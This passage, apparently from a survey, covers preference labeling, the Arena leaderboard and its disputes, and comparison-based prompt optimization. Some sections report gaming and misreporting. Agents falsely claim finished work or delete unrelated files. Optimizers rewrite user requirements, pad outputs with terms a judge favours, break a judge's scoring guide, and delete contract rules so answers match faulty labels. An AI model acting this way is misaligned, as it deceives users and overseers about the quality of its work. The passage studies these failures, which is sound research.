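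The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The estimate combines scores from researchers who had often read only one proposal of a pair. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, so 77% may be too low. With only 92 pairs in total, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was clearly worse than the researchers and may be no better than chance. It matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies only about four matches on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on those 18 pairs, models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers the question.

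Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were at the frontier on general agent benchmarks. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair trial, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might improve both scores. But developers who label pairs in bulk also want quick verdicts, so the test conditions are realistic for that purpose.

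### The case for model labels

Defenders of model labels reply that they are cheap, consistent and good enough for many tasks. The evidence is strongest on cost. Skywork's human labels cost 10 to 70 cents each, so labeling all 40 million pairs by hand would have cost $4 million to $28 million. At the team's pace, it would also have taken more than 250 years. In their budget, Liu and colleagues assume five cents for a guided LLM label and one cent per pair for automatic filtering.

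Consistency is a weaker argument for labels written by models. One model with one set of instructions may apply the same standard throughout, but another model may apply a different one. On the 266 pairs that the students judged, GPT-4 gave the UltraFeedback policy an average win rate of 67.3% and Claude 3 gave it 76.1%. A judge can also repeat the same error, such as overrating long responses.

There is good evidence that model labels are adequate for general chat. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on each public dataset. The one trained on a version of UltraFeedback averaged 68.8, compared with 68.2 for HelpSteer3 and 63.6 for HelpSteer2, both of which NVIDIA paid human raters to label. UltraFeedback is several times larger than either, so this doesn't show that GPT-4's labels were individually better, but a developer with a fixed budget can buy many more of them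 than human labels.

For questions with objective answers, the evidence favors using people and models together. Liu and colleagues write that LLMs labeled mathematics and code more reliably than their raters did. Yet when they relabeled their human-checked pairs, LLMs alone matched 75% of the labels on objective questions, people without LLM tools matched 81%, and LLMs guided by similar human-checked examples matched 93%. The original raters had used LLM tools, which may have raised the scores of the methods that involve LLMs. The team also could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of 2025 on millions of pairs, so LLMs alone may now do better on such questions.

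## Arena: public votes used to rank models and to pick test prompts

Arena, a website that ranks language models, collects preferences from anyone who visits, whereas developers chose all the raters and models that labeled the datasets above. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed it LMArena. It is now a company called Arena.

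### From votes to a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where visitors type any request and get answers from two unnamed models. They vote for the better answer, call a tie or mark both as bad. The site names the models only after the vote. Because visitors write their own prompts, they know what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's raters often had to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. But nobody screens the visitors, tells them what to reward or makes them check facts.

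Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into a ranking, scoring each model rather than each response. If model A has strength β(A) and model B has strength β(B), the predicted chance that A wins a vote is σ(β(A) − β(B)). Each model has the same strength on every prompt, so the strengths are determined up to a single constant added to all of them. Two models that have never been paired in a vote can still be compared through shared opponents. But the ranking depends on what visitors ask, so a model that excels at tax questions gains little if few visitors ask about tax law.

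Arena reports strengths on the scale used for chess ratings, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

In January 2025, the highest-scoring single model on the site was Google's Gemini-exp-1206, with 1364 points, and an experimental system reached 1389. This 25-point gap implies that the leader would win 53.6% of votes between the two, excluding ties, and even a 100-point gap implies only 64%. Since November 2025, Arena has listed each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks it could have, given the uncertainty in the scores.

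### Separating style from substance

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, added length and layout to the regression. For each vote, the group measured how the two answers differed in length and in their use of headings, bold text and lists. The predicted chance that A wins became σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ·d), where d is the set of style differences and γ is their estimated effects. If two models are equally strong and the difference in length adds 0.25 to the term in brackets, the longer answer should win 56% of the time. Those extra wins are attributed to length, so the estimated strengths compare the models as if their answers had the same length and layout.

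Length had a much larger effect than any kind of formatting. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard prompts.

The correction can go too far. When an answer is longer because it includes a useful explanation, the regression may treat part of that quality as style. It also doesn't adjust for features that nobody measured, such as a flattering or overconfident tone.

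### A ranking for each prompt

A single ranking also hides differences between subjects, but a separate ranking for each subject can require many votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for querying databases. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, but only 0.6% of Arena's prompts involve SQL, so the site would have to collect around a million votes in total to produce one.

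Frick and colleagues, several of whom ran Arena, instead trained language models to predict a separate Bradley–Terry score for each model on each prompt. Their training data contained up to 1.5 million votes on 130 models. Their method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, needs only the prompt, so it can pick a model before any of them has answered, whereas a reward model can only score a finished response.

One version also used "both bad" votes. The team added an imaginary bad model with a score fixed at zero and assumed that two low-scoring models were more likely to receive a "both bad" vote. This removes the free constant, so a low score now means both that a model loses to its rivals and that voters would probably find its answer bad.

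The team tested the predictions on 41,507 votes held out of training. Arena's overall ranking predicted these votes better than a coin flip would, and the gain from the overall ranking to the best version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard was several times larger than the gain from a coin flip to the overall ranking. Much of what can be predicted about a vote evidently depends on the prompt.

In January 2025, the team entered four such systems in Arena as if they were ordinary models. Each sent every prompt to whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted score. After 8,616 votes, all four ranked above Gemini-exp-1206. The best scored 1389 points, which implies the 53.6% win rate calculated above. When the team compared each system's score in its worst category of prompts, the lead over the best single model grew to 51 points, or a win rate of 57%. The largest system sent many mathematics prompts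 to OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and creative ones to Gemini.

A developer can also limit the average spending per answer. The system then chooses the mix of models with the highest expected win rate within that limit. For example, if a strong model costs five cents per answer, a weaker one costs one cent, and the limit is three cents, the system sends the prompt to each model half the time.

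All of this optimizes for votes, so the team also tested the system on questions with objective answers. On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions that a program can grade, the largest system scored 59.3, higher than any single model it could choose from. Votes on particular kinds of prompts therefore contain some information about which model will be correct. That information may be fairly crude, though, since a system could do well by learning to send mathematics and code to a reasoning model.

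### Choosing test prompts that tell models apart

Arena's visitors supply prompts as well as votes, and developers can use those prompts to build benchmarks. Many of the prompts are unsuitable because almost any model can answer them. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced BenchBuilder, which filters the prompts. It groups them by topic and uses a language model to check each one for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. It then keeps the topics with the most demanding prompts and samples across them so that no subject dominates. The resulting benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, has 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. Evaluating a model on it costs about $20, according to the paper.

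The team judged the benchmark by two measures. Separability is the share of model pairs that the benchmark can tell apart, meaning that their confidence intervals do not overlap. Agreement with confidence compares the benchmark's rankings with Arena's votes and averages a score over all pairs: +1 if both confidently rank the pair in the same order, −1 if they confidently rank it in opposite orders, and 0 if either cannot separate the models. For example, ten models form 45 pairs. If a benchmark separates 40 of them, and the votes confirm 38 and contradict two, its separability is 40/45, or 89%, and its agreement is (38 − 2)/45, or 80%. A benchmark made of easy prompts would score close to zero on both measures because it would separate few models, even if it never ranked a pair wrongly.

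Arena-Hard-Auto's ranking of models reached 98.6% agreement with Arena's. Matching a ranking is easier than predicting individual votes, because a judge's errors on single prompts can cancel out over 500 prompts. The agreement also may not last once developers start training for the benchmark.

A developer may instead want to keep an existing benchmark and change how much each question counts. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues tested a way to do this in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (February 2026). They scored each model by a weighted sum of its results on the questions, and fitted the weights with the ordinary reward-model loss, comparing whole models instead of responses. Training raises the weights of questions that the preferred models tend to get right and lowers the weights of questions that favor the others.

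The team had results for 4,364 models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. No human ranking covers that many models, so the team simulated one by using reward models to score each model's responses to a sixth benchmark. Those scores determined the target order. The training preferences came from HelpSteer for helpfulness and UltraFeedback for honesty. The team learned weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones. For models with more than 70 billion parameters, the percentage of pairs in the target order was as follows:

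| Target (reward model) | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 54.2 | 67.5 | 77.8 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 48.0 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 55.9 | 69.4 | 77.4 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 56.7 | 67.9 | 74.6 |

Guessing would score 50, so the ordinary benchmarks were almost useless for predicting these preferences. Learned weights helped a great deal in three of the four cases, but in the fourth they did no better than the single task that best matched the target.

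The method needs a lot of data, roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. An existing technique for shortening benchmarks cut the questions to 1,500 with no loss of accuracy. Some groups of only 20 models also worked, but the team found them by trying many groups and checking the results, and could not work out how to pick a good group in advance.

Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may not capture how much people's preferences vary. They also note that anyone with a reliable target ranking may not need another benchmark, and that the method works only if the benchmark already correlates somewhat with the target. The results show that exam questions can predict a reward model's ranking of unfamiliar models, but it is still unknown whether they can predict a ranking based on real votes.

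### The dispute over private tests

Arena's ranking became so prominent that developers had strong reasons to optimize for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of two million votes involving 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than expected.

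Their first complaint was about private testing. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and publishes scores only for models that become public. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. A developer that tests many variants and releases the one with the highest score is doing best-of-n sampling with models instead of responses. Each score is partly luck, so the highest of several scores is too high on average, even if the variants are identical.

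The two sides disagree about how much this matters. From their simulations, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that these numbers result from a spread in quality that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

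The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference could easily be chance, but a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from such chance differences. The intervals extended about 21 points either way, which suggests a standard error of 10 to 11 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, enough to make an even contest look like a 53% win rate until new votes corrected the score.

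New votes do not remove real differences between variants. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them, although their intervals also overlapped slightly. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. This is convincing only if voters prefer the more useful version. If they prefer a version for its formatting or tone, more votes will only confirm its lead.

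Singh and colleagues also found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspected that only some providers knew private testing was an option. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. In its reply, Arena adopted neither proposal. It planned to state explicitly that developers may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct a score inflated by luck, but the developer could still hide its weaker results.

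### The dispute over data

A company that serves its own model also gets data from every contest the model enters, because it can record the prompts people send. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests. The highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

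Arena objected that open models had 40.9% of contests, and that an 8.8% figure in the study left out models such as Llama. But the study also reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The real disagreement is over whether the remaining share for proprietary models is fair. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a sensible policy for a website, but it gives the leading companies more data they can use to stay ahead.

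Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without notice, although it listed only 47 as retired. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. Removals affect the ranking as well as fairness, because Bradley–Terry can only compare models linked through shared opponents.

To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained versions of one model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. Arena replied, correctly, that Arena-Hard involves no human votes, so the experiment does not show a gain on Arena itself. The result is still at least some evidence about Arena, because Arena-Hard is promoted mainly for its agreement with Arena. The limited gains elsewhere suggest that the model had mostly learned what scores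 well on this kind of test.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version Meta had tuned for conversation, not from the model people could download. The announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, but many readers missed it.

Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers, changed its rules, and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd. Meta did not explain exactly how the two models differed, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one change. The drop still suggests that a developer can gain dozens of places by tuning a model for voters. More votes on the experimental version would not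 have revealed the problem.

### Alignment tests alongside the votes

Arena has since become a large business. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to Reuters, and at $3.1 billion in October, when it raised another $200 million, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that it had $100 million in annualized revenue by June. The revenue comes from selling detailed analyses of models' performance to AI developers and other companies. These customers pay according to how much they use the service, so the income may not recur. Arena now sells to some of the companies whose models it ranks, which makes the rules on private testing and retired models more important.

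Visitors have also started giving models longer jobs. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks for agents, which are models that can take actions such as running code or searching the web. Writing code was the most common task. Visitors can judge whether they like the result but may not check every step that led to it.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference rankings measure how persuasive a model is to typical users, not how well it performs long tasks with real consequences. The LiveBench result suggests that this criticism is too harsh for short questions with clear answers. The criticism is more serious for agents, because a visitor may have little to judge by except the agent's own account of its work.

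In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks whether models take actions the user did not ask for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the preliminary list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. According to IT之家, Arena said that fixed benchmarks stop working once models can detect that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use.

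Votes alone would be a poor way to find these faults. Suppose two agents try to repair a program and both leave two tests failing. One reports the failures, while the other reports that everything works. A visitor who does not run the tests will probably vote for the second agent, so the false report would raise that agent's ranking. An agent that deletes unrelated files may also win the vote if the visitor doesn't notice.

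Harmful requests create a different problem, because a visitor who wants help with a scam has reason to vote for the model that provides it. Arena therefore used visitors' prompts but not their votes for its first agent safety ranking, published on December 3, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models, in an environment without internet access. Other models then graded whether each response had actually helped.

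The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Over five attempts, MiniMax's model complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If each attempt had independently carried a 44.2% chance of compliance, that figure would have been about 95%, so the model must have refused some requests much more reliably than others. Arena calls the ranking a preview, and it does not yet cover closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. In 29.5% of cases, the model took an action before refusing, so a visitor who read only the final message would have seen a refusal.

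## APOHF, PDO and PrefPO: choosing an instruction by comparing its outputs

Arena ranks models by comparing their outputs, and a developer can choose an instruction prompt in much the same way. Suppose a company has 50 versions of the instructions for its customer-service chatbot. If it had a few hundred customer questions with correct answers, it could score every version and keep the best. Often it has only the questions, plus a person or an LLM judge who can say which of two replies is better. The InstructGPT team had already built a reward model, so it could use that model's scores to pick a prefix for GPT-3, but a developer with a new task usually has no reward model.

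Fifty instructions form 1,225 pairs, so comparing every pair on 20 questions takes 24,500 judgments, most of them on instructions that are plainly not the best. Finding the best option with far fewer comparisons is known as the dueling bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, who must divide the plays between the machine that looks best and others that might turn out better. In the ordinary version, the gambler sees what each machine pays. In the dueling version, the gambler picks two machines and learns only which one did better. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021) surveys the research on this problem, much of which predates chatbots.

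### How APOHF picks two instructions

In *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) treated the search for an instruction as a dueling bandit problem. Their algorithm, APOHF, starts from examples of the task, such as words paired with their opposites. ChatGPT reads five examples at a time and guesses the instruction behind them, until there are 200 candidates. Another language model converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small neural network then predicts a score for each instruction from its embedding.

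Each round then has four steps:

1. APOHF trains the network from scratch on all the comparisons so far. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with one score per instruction instead of one per response.
2. It picks the instruction with the highest predicted score, the favorite.
3. It picks a challenger, the instruction with the highest total of predicted score plus ν times uncertainty, where ν sets how much the search values exploration.
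4. The user sees one response from each instruction and says which is better.

The uncertainty term measures how differently the network processes a candidate and the favorite, given the pairs it has already been trained on. Suppose the favorite has a predicted score of 3.0. One rival is nearly a paraphrase of it and has a score of 2.8 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Another is worded quite differently and has a score of 2.2 and an uncertainty of 0.9. At ν = 1 their totals are 2.9 and 3.1, so the second becomes the challenger. At ν = 0 the formula would pick the favorite again, and the duel would provide no information because it would compare the favorite with itself.

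After the last round, APOHF recommends the instruction with the highest predicted score among those it has tried. Lin and colleagues tested it for 150 rounds on each of 30 simple language tasks. On the antonym task, the recommended instruction was at first "add the prefix 'un-'", which gave 45% accuracy. Within ten rounds it was "provide the opposite of the given words", which gave 70%. A task about picking the larger of two animals took longer. After 60 rounds the best instruction told the model to avoid fish, and one that mentioned size reached 100% only by round 120. On average APOHF found better instructions than random search and two other bandit methods. The choice of pairs matters as well as the network. In a related test on choosing responses, results were much worse when the team kept the network but picked the pairs at random.

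*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, analyzes the selection rule mathematically. It defines regret as how far the options tried in a round fall short of the best one, and proves that, under certain assumptions, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof needs a very wide network, and the required width grows with the number of rounds and options. APOHF's network has only 32 units in each hidden layer. The theorem is a reason to expect the rule to work, but it doesn't guarantee that APOHF will find the best instruction in 150 rounds. The paper's own experiments used only synthetic data.

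### The simulated users

Lin and colleagues simulated the human feedback in these experiments. They measured each instruction's accuracy on 20 validation examples and treated that as its true score. They then drew the winner of each comparison at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability, and gave APOHF only the winners. Simulation makes it easy to check whether the search succeeded, but the result depends heavily on how often the simulated user picks the lower-scoring instruction.

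Under the procedure described in the main text, the simulated user would make mistakes almost half the time. Instructions with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 have a score gap of 0.2, and σ(0.2) is 0.55, so the user would pick the better one only 55% of the time. Separating the two by direct comparison alone would take roughly 390 duels at the usual 95% level, more than twice the length of a whole experiment. According to an appendix, however, the team rescaled all scores to a mean of zero and a variance of 100 so that the simulated preferences would not be too noisy. If the accuracies in the pool had a standard deviation of 0.2, the same two instructions would be 10 points apart, and the better one would win more than 99.99% of the time. With that rescaling, the simulated user would almost never err except on near-ties.

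A real user would probably fall between these extremes, because people see one response from each instruction rather than an average over 20 examples. If the two instructions make mistakes independently, both responses will be right or both wrong on 66% of inputs. A user who always picks the correct response when only one is correct, and otherwise chooses at random, would prefer the better instruction 60% of the time. It would take about 96 direct comparisons to establish that lead. APOHF can use fewer, because comparing two instructions also changes its predictions for similar ones.

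In the team's own noise test, APOHF's advantage shrank as the simulated preferences became less reliable, and eventually all the methods performed about equally. The experiments show that the search works when the comparisons are informative, but not how many comparisons a person would have to make.

Lin and colleagues simulated the user in two other ways. For image prompts, the "user" preferred whichever image was more similar to a target. For choosing among 50 responses to one question, the user was a small reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. On a question about what to do in Atlantic City, the chosen response changed over 20 rounds from one long sentence to a detailed numbered list, and its score rose from 82 to 180. Some visitors would want the list, but a reward model that overvalues length would produce the same result.

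### How PDO defines the best instruction

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), a team from Pennsylvania State University and Meta, argued in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* that collecting human comparisons for every new task is impractical, and used an LLM judge instead. Their method, PDO, also drops the assumption that all instructions lie on one scale, and keeps a separate record of wins and losses for every pair of instructions.

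Without a single scale, the meaning of "best" is less obvious. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one always exists unless the top scores tie, but real comparisons may not produce one. For example, a concise instruction might beat a polite one, which beats a detailed one, which in turn beats the concise one. PDO therefore looks for a Copeland winner, the option that beats the most opponents. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is also the Copeland winner.

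Ranking instructions by how many opponents they beat ignores the margin of victory. In a pool of ten, an instruction that wins 51% of its comparisons with each of the other nine ranks above one that beats eight rivals 90% of the time and narrowly loses to the first. A developer who cares about average quality might well prefer the second.

### One round of Double Thompson Sampling

PDO uses Double Thompson Sampling, which Huasen Wu and Xin Liu introduced in 2016, to choose which pair to compare. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible value for each unknown quantity, then acts as if those values were true. The draws for an option with little data vary widely, so it sometimes looks good enough to try, while an option with a long losing record rarely does.

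Suppose there are three instructions, A, B and C. In the first three rounds, the judge compared each pair on ten questions. PDO puts a margin of √(α log t / N) around each observed win rate, where t is the round, N is the number of comparisons for that pair and α is a constant. In round 4, with α = 0.5 and N = 10, the margin is 0.26.

| Pair | Wins so far | Plausible win rate of the instruction named first |
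|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7–3 | 0.44 to 0.96 |
| A against C | 6–4 | 0.34 to 0.86 |
| B against C | 9–1 | 0.64 to 1 |

PDO begins by counting how many rivals each instruction could plausibly beat. A could beat both B and C. B could also beat both of its rivals, because its win rate against A might be as high as 0.56. C might beat A, but its win rate against B is at most 0.36, so C cannot be the favorite this round.

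PDO then draws random win rates for A and B, which tend to fall near the observed ones. Each draw comes from a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with parameters equal to wins plus one and losses plus one. Suppose A's drawn rates are 0.71 against B and 0.56 against C, while B's are 0.38 against A and 0.85 against C. A's rate is above one half against two rivals and B's against only one, so A becomes the favorite.

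The challenger has to be an instruction that A has not clearly beaten, meaning that the lower end of A's range against it is 0.5 or less. B and C both qualify. PDO then makes a fresh set of draws, which is why the sampling is called "double". If the draws are 0.29 for B against A and 0.47 for C against A, C becomes the challenger, even though it could not have been the favorite. The judge compares A and C on ten more questions. If A wins eight, its record against C becomes 14–6. The next round then begins.

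This procedure can only find the best instruction already in the pool. To improve the pool, PDO periodically has a language model rewrite the leading instruction and adds the rewrite as a new candidate. In one test, the team started with 20 instructions and twice replaced the ten weakest with rewrites of the leader. Compared with keeping the original 20, this improved accuracy significantly on eight of 16 tasks and reduced it on none.

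### PDO's results and the geometric task

Wu and colleagues tested PDO on 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems with known answers. They hid the known answers during the search and used them only to evaluate the final instruction. One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote the instructions, answered the questions and judged the answers. When two instructions led to different answers, the judge had to choose the correct one. When the answers matched, it compared the reasoning.

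Among methods that used no labels, PDO had the highest average accuracy on 13 of the 16 tasks. Its largest leads were on tracking seven objects as people swap them (64.1%, against 54.3% for the next best method) and working out who is telling the truth (94.2% against 86.1%). Many of the other leads were smaller than the variation between runs. On two of the three tasks that PDO did not win, its instruction did worse than no added instruction.

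The third was a geometric task, in which the model names the shape that a set of drawing commands produces. PDO's instruction reached 59.8%, compared with 65.0% for SPO, a simpler method in which a judge compares the current instruction with a new one and discards the loser. PDO had generated better instructions than the one it chose, since accuracy was 11.4 points higher when the team used labels to pick from its candidates. The weak point was the judge, which chose the correct answer only 59% of the time when two answers differed, compared with 89% on the object-tracking task.

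A judge that is right only 59% of the time hides most of the difference between two instructions. Suppose instruction A is right and B is wrong on 30% of questions, and the reverse is true on 20%, so A's advantage is ten percentage points. The judge will pick A on 25.9% of all questions and B on 24.1%, which shrinks the advantage to 1.8 points. Any preference the judge has for a certain style of reasoning on the remaining questions can easily outweigh that. A judge that is right 87% of the time would preserve 7.4 points, and confirming that lead would take roughly one-seventeenth as many comparisons.

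Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose correctly 87% of the time on the geometric task. PDO with this judge found better instructions than SPO at every budget Wu and colleagues tried. They suggest using an expensive model to judge the contests and then giving the winning instruction to a cheaper model that serves customers. This makes sense because the judging happens once, but a developer without an answer key has no direct way to learn that the cheap judge chooses correctly only 59% of the time. Labeling 50 or 100 questions on which the answers differ would be enough to detect a judge that weak.

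### Testing for circular judging

PDO's other experiments used open-ended questions from MS MARCO, a set of real search queries. The same Llama model guided the search for an instruction and graded the final responses from 1 to 5, although it was given a reference answer for grading. An instruction might therefore score well simply because it produces the kind of response that Llama tends to rate highly.

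To test for this, Wu and colleagues took ten instructions from PDO and ten from SPO and had models from other companies regrade the same saved responses. PDO led by 0.18 points under Llama, 0.12 under Mistral-Large, 0.19 under GPT-4o, 0.20 under Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 under Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ten graduate students also compared 20 pairs of responses that Llama had scored differently, without knowing which method had produced which. On average, 87% of them agreed with Llama's scores about which response was better.

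These checks make it unlikely that PDO's lead comes only from Llama's biases. But the regrading covered only one of the four question types, and SPO also optimizes for an LLM judge. If both methods produce confident, well-organized responses that every model overrates, comparing them with each other would not reveal the problem.

The MS MARCO tests also support comparing responses over grading them one at a time. When the judge instead scored each response from 1 to 5 during the search, without seeing a reference answer, the instruction with the highest average was worse in seven of eight cases than the one PDO chose through comparisons. How the pairs were chosen mattered less than it did for APOHF. On questions asking for a description, choosing pairs by Double Thompson Sampling led to an average grade of 4.61 after 15 rounds, compared with 4.48 for random pairs.

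### PrefPO and written feedback

PDO records which instruction won but not why. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), published in March by researchers at Distyl AI, also uses the judge's reasons. PrefPO picks two instructions at random from a small pool and generates responses with each. A judge reads the responses and a plain-language description of what the developer wants, then picks the better set and explains what was wrong with the other. The judge never sees the instructions, so an instruction can't win by describing good behavior that it fails to produce. A model then rewrites the losing instruction using the feedback, and the new version joins the pool. The researchers repeated this 15 times, with GPT-4o generating the responses and GPT-5 judging and rewriting.

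PrefPO improves the losing instruction because the feedback describes its faults, and fixing them can produce an instruction better than either of the originals. This also keeps PrefPO from rewriting the same text repeatedly, as TextGrad does. In TextGrad, an older method, one model criticizes the current output and another revises the prompt. In one test, TextGrad's prompts grew to 14.7 times their original length, while PrefPO's grew to 4.7 times.

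On nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, PrefPO averaged 87.5% when the judge could see the correct answers to 50 training questions, about the same as the best competing methods. Without those answers it averaged 83.9%. GPT-4o reached 82.9% with nothing but three worked examples in its prompt, so a label-free search gained only one point over a much simpler approach. The average also hides large differences between tasks:

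| Task | With labels (%) | Without labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pronouns | 81.8 | 67.7 |
| Geometric shapes | 91.5 | 80.7 |
| Movie recommendations | 85.9 | 77.4 |
| Logical fallacies | 91.9 | 92.9 |

Labels made little difference on six tasks but a large one on the three at the top of the table. On the pronoun task, adding more unlabeled questions did not help, probably because the judge could not tell which answers were right. The runs "without labels" may still have used some, because the phrase refers to the training questions, and Singhal and colleagues normally choose the final instruction using a labeled validation set when one exists.

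### Prompts that game the criteria

PrefPO's second test was IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 requests that include requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. Each method rewrote every request to help GPT-4o meet the requirements more reliably. With PrefPO's rewrites, GPT-4o met every requirement in all 20 attempts on 82.4% of the requests, compared with 84.5% for TextGrad, a difference well within the margin of error.

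Many of the rewritten prompts met the requirements by changing them. One user had asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad's version required exactly 65. Other prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the user had never mentioned. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking. An LLM judge flagged it in 37% of PrefPO's prompts and 86% of TextGrad's. When the researchers told PrefPO to make only minimal changes, its rate of prompt hacking fell to 31%, but the share of requests that passed all 20 attempts also fell, to 75.7%.

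The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which had not been optimized. If it wrongly flags clean prompts at that rate and misses no real cases, the true figures are closer to 28% and 84%. No person checked the classifications. Some of the changes are also fairly harmless, since a writer who needs at least 50 sentences might sensibly aim for a few more. But a user who wanted to allow any length above the minimum loses that option, and the pass rate doesn't measure this loss.

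### A higher pass rate with no better work

In these IFEval-Hard prompts, the optimizer exploited explicit requirements. An LLM judge also has unwritten preferences, including the length and order biases that affect judges of training data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what happened when a model repeatedly rewrote prompts for systems that review contracts and code, keeping the changes that raised the score.

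In one case, an assistant had to find clauses that broke a company's rules and explain the problem. A judge compared each explanation with one by a human reviewer. The optimizer found that the judge gave heavy weight to certain terms, so it added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant's precision at finding the clauses did not change.

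This is a single incident from a private system, and most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases. The result comes from one run, but rerunning an unchanged test usually moved the score by at most one case, so chance can't explain such a large jump. The incident shows that a big improvement in score can be entirely cosmetic, but not how often that happens. The problem was visible only because the company also measured precision, which didn't depend on the judge's opinion of the explanations.

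Other failures came from the scoring software and the data rather than the judge's preferences. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced a code-quality judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning scores, and the software that read its output filled in a 3 out of 5 for each missing one. These 3s were closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt. In another case, faulty data labeled a contract acceptable even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The assistant had correctly objected to the contract, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the assistant's instructions to make its answer match the label.

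### Changing weights, selecting outputs and editing prompts

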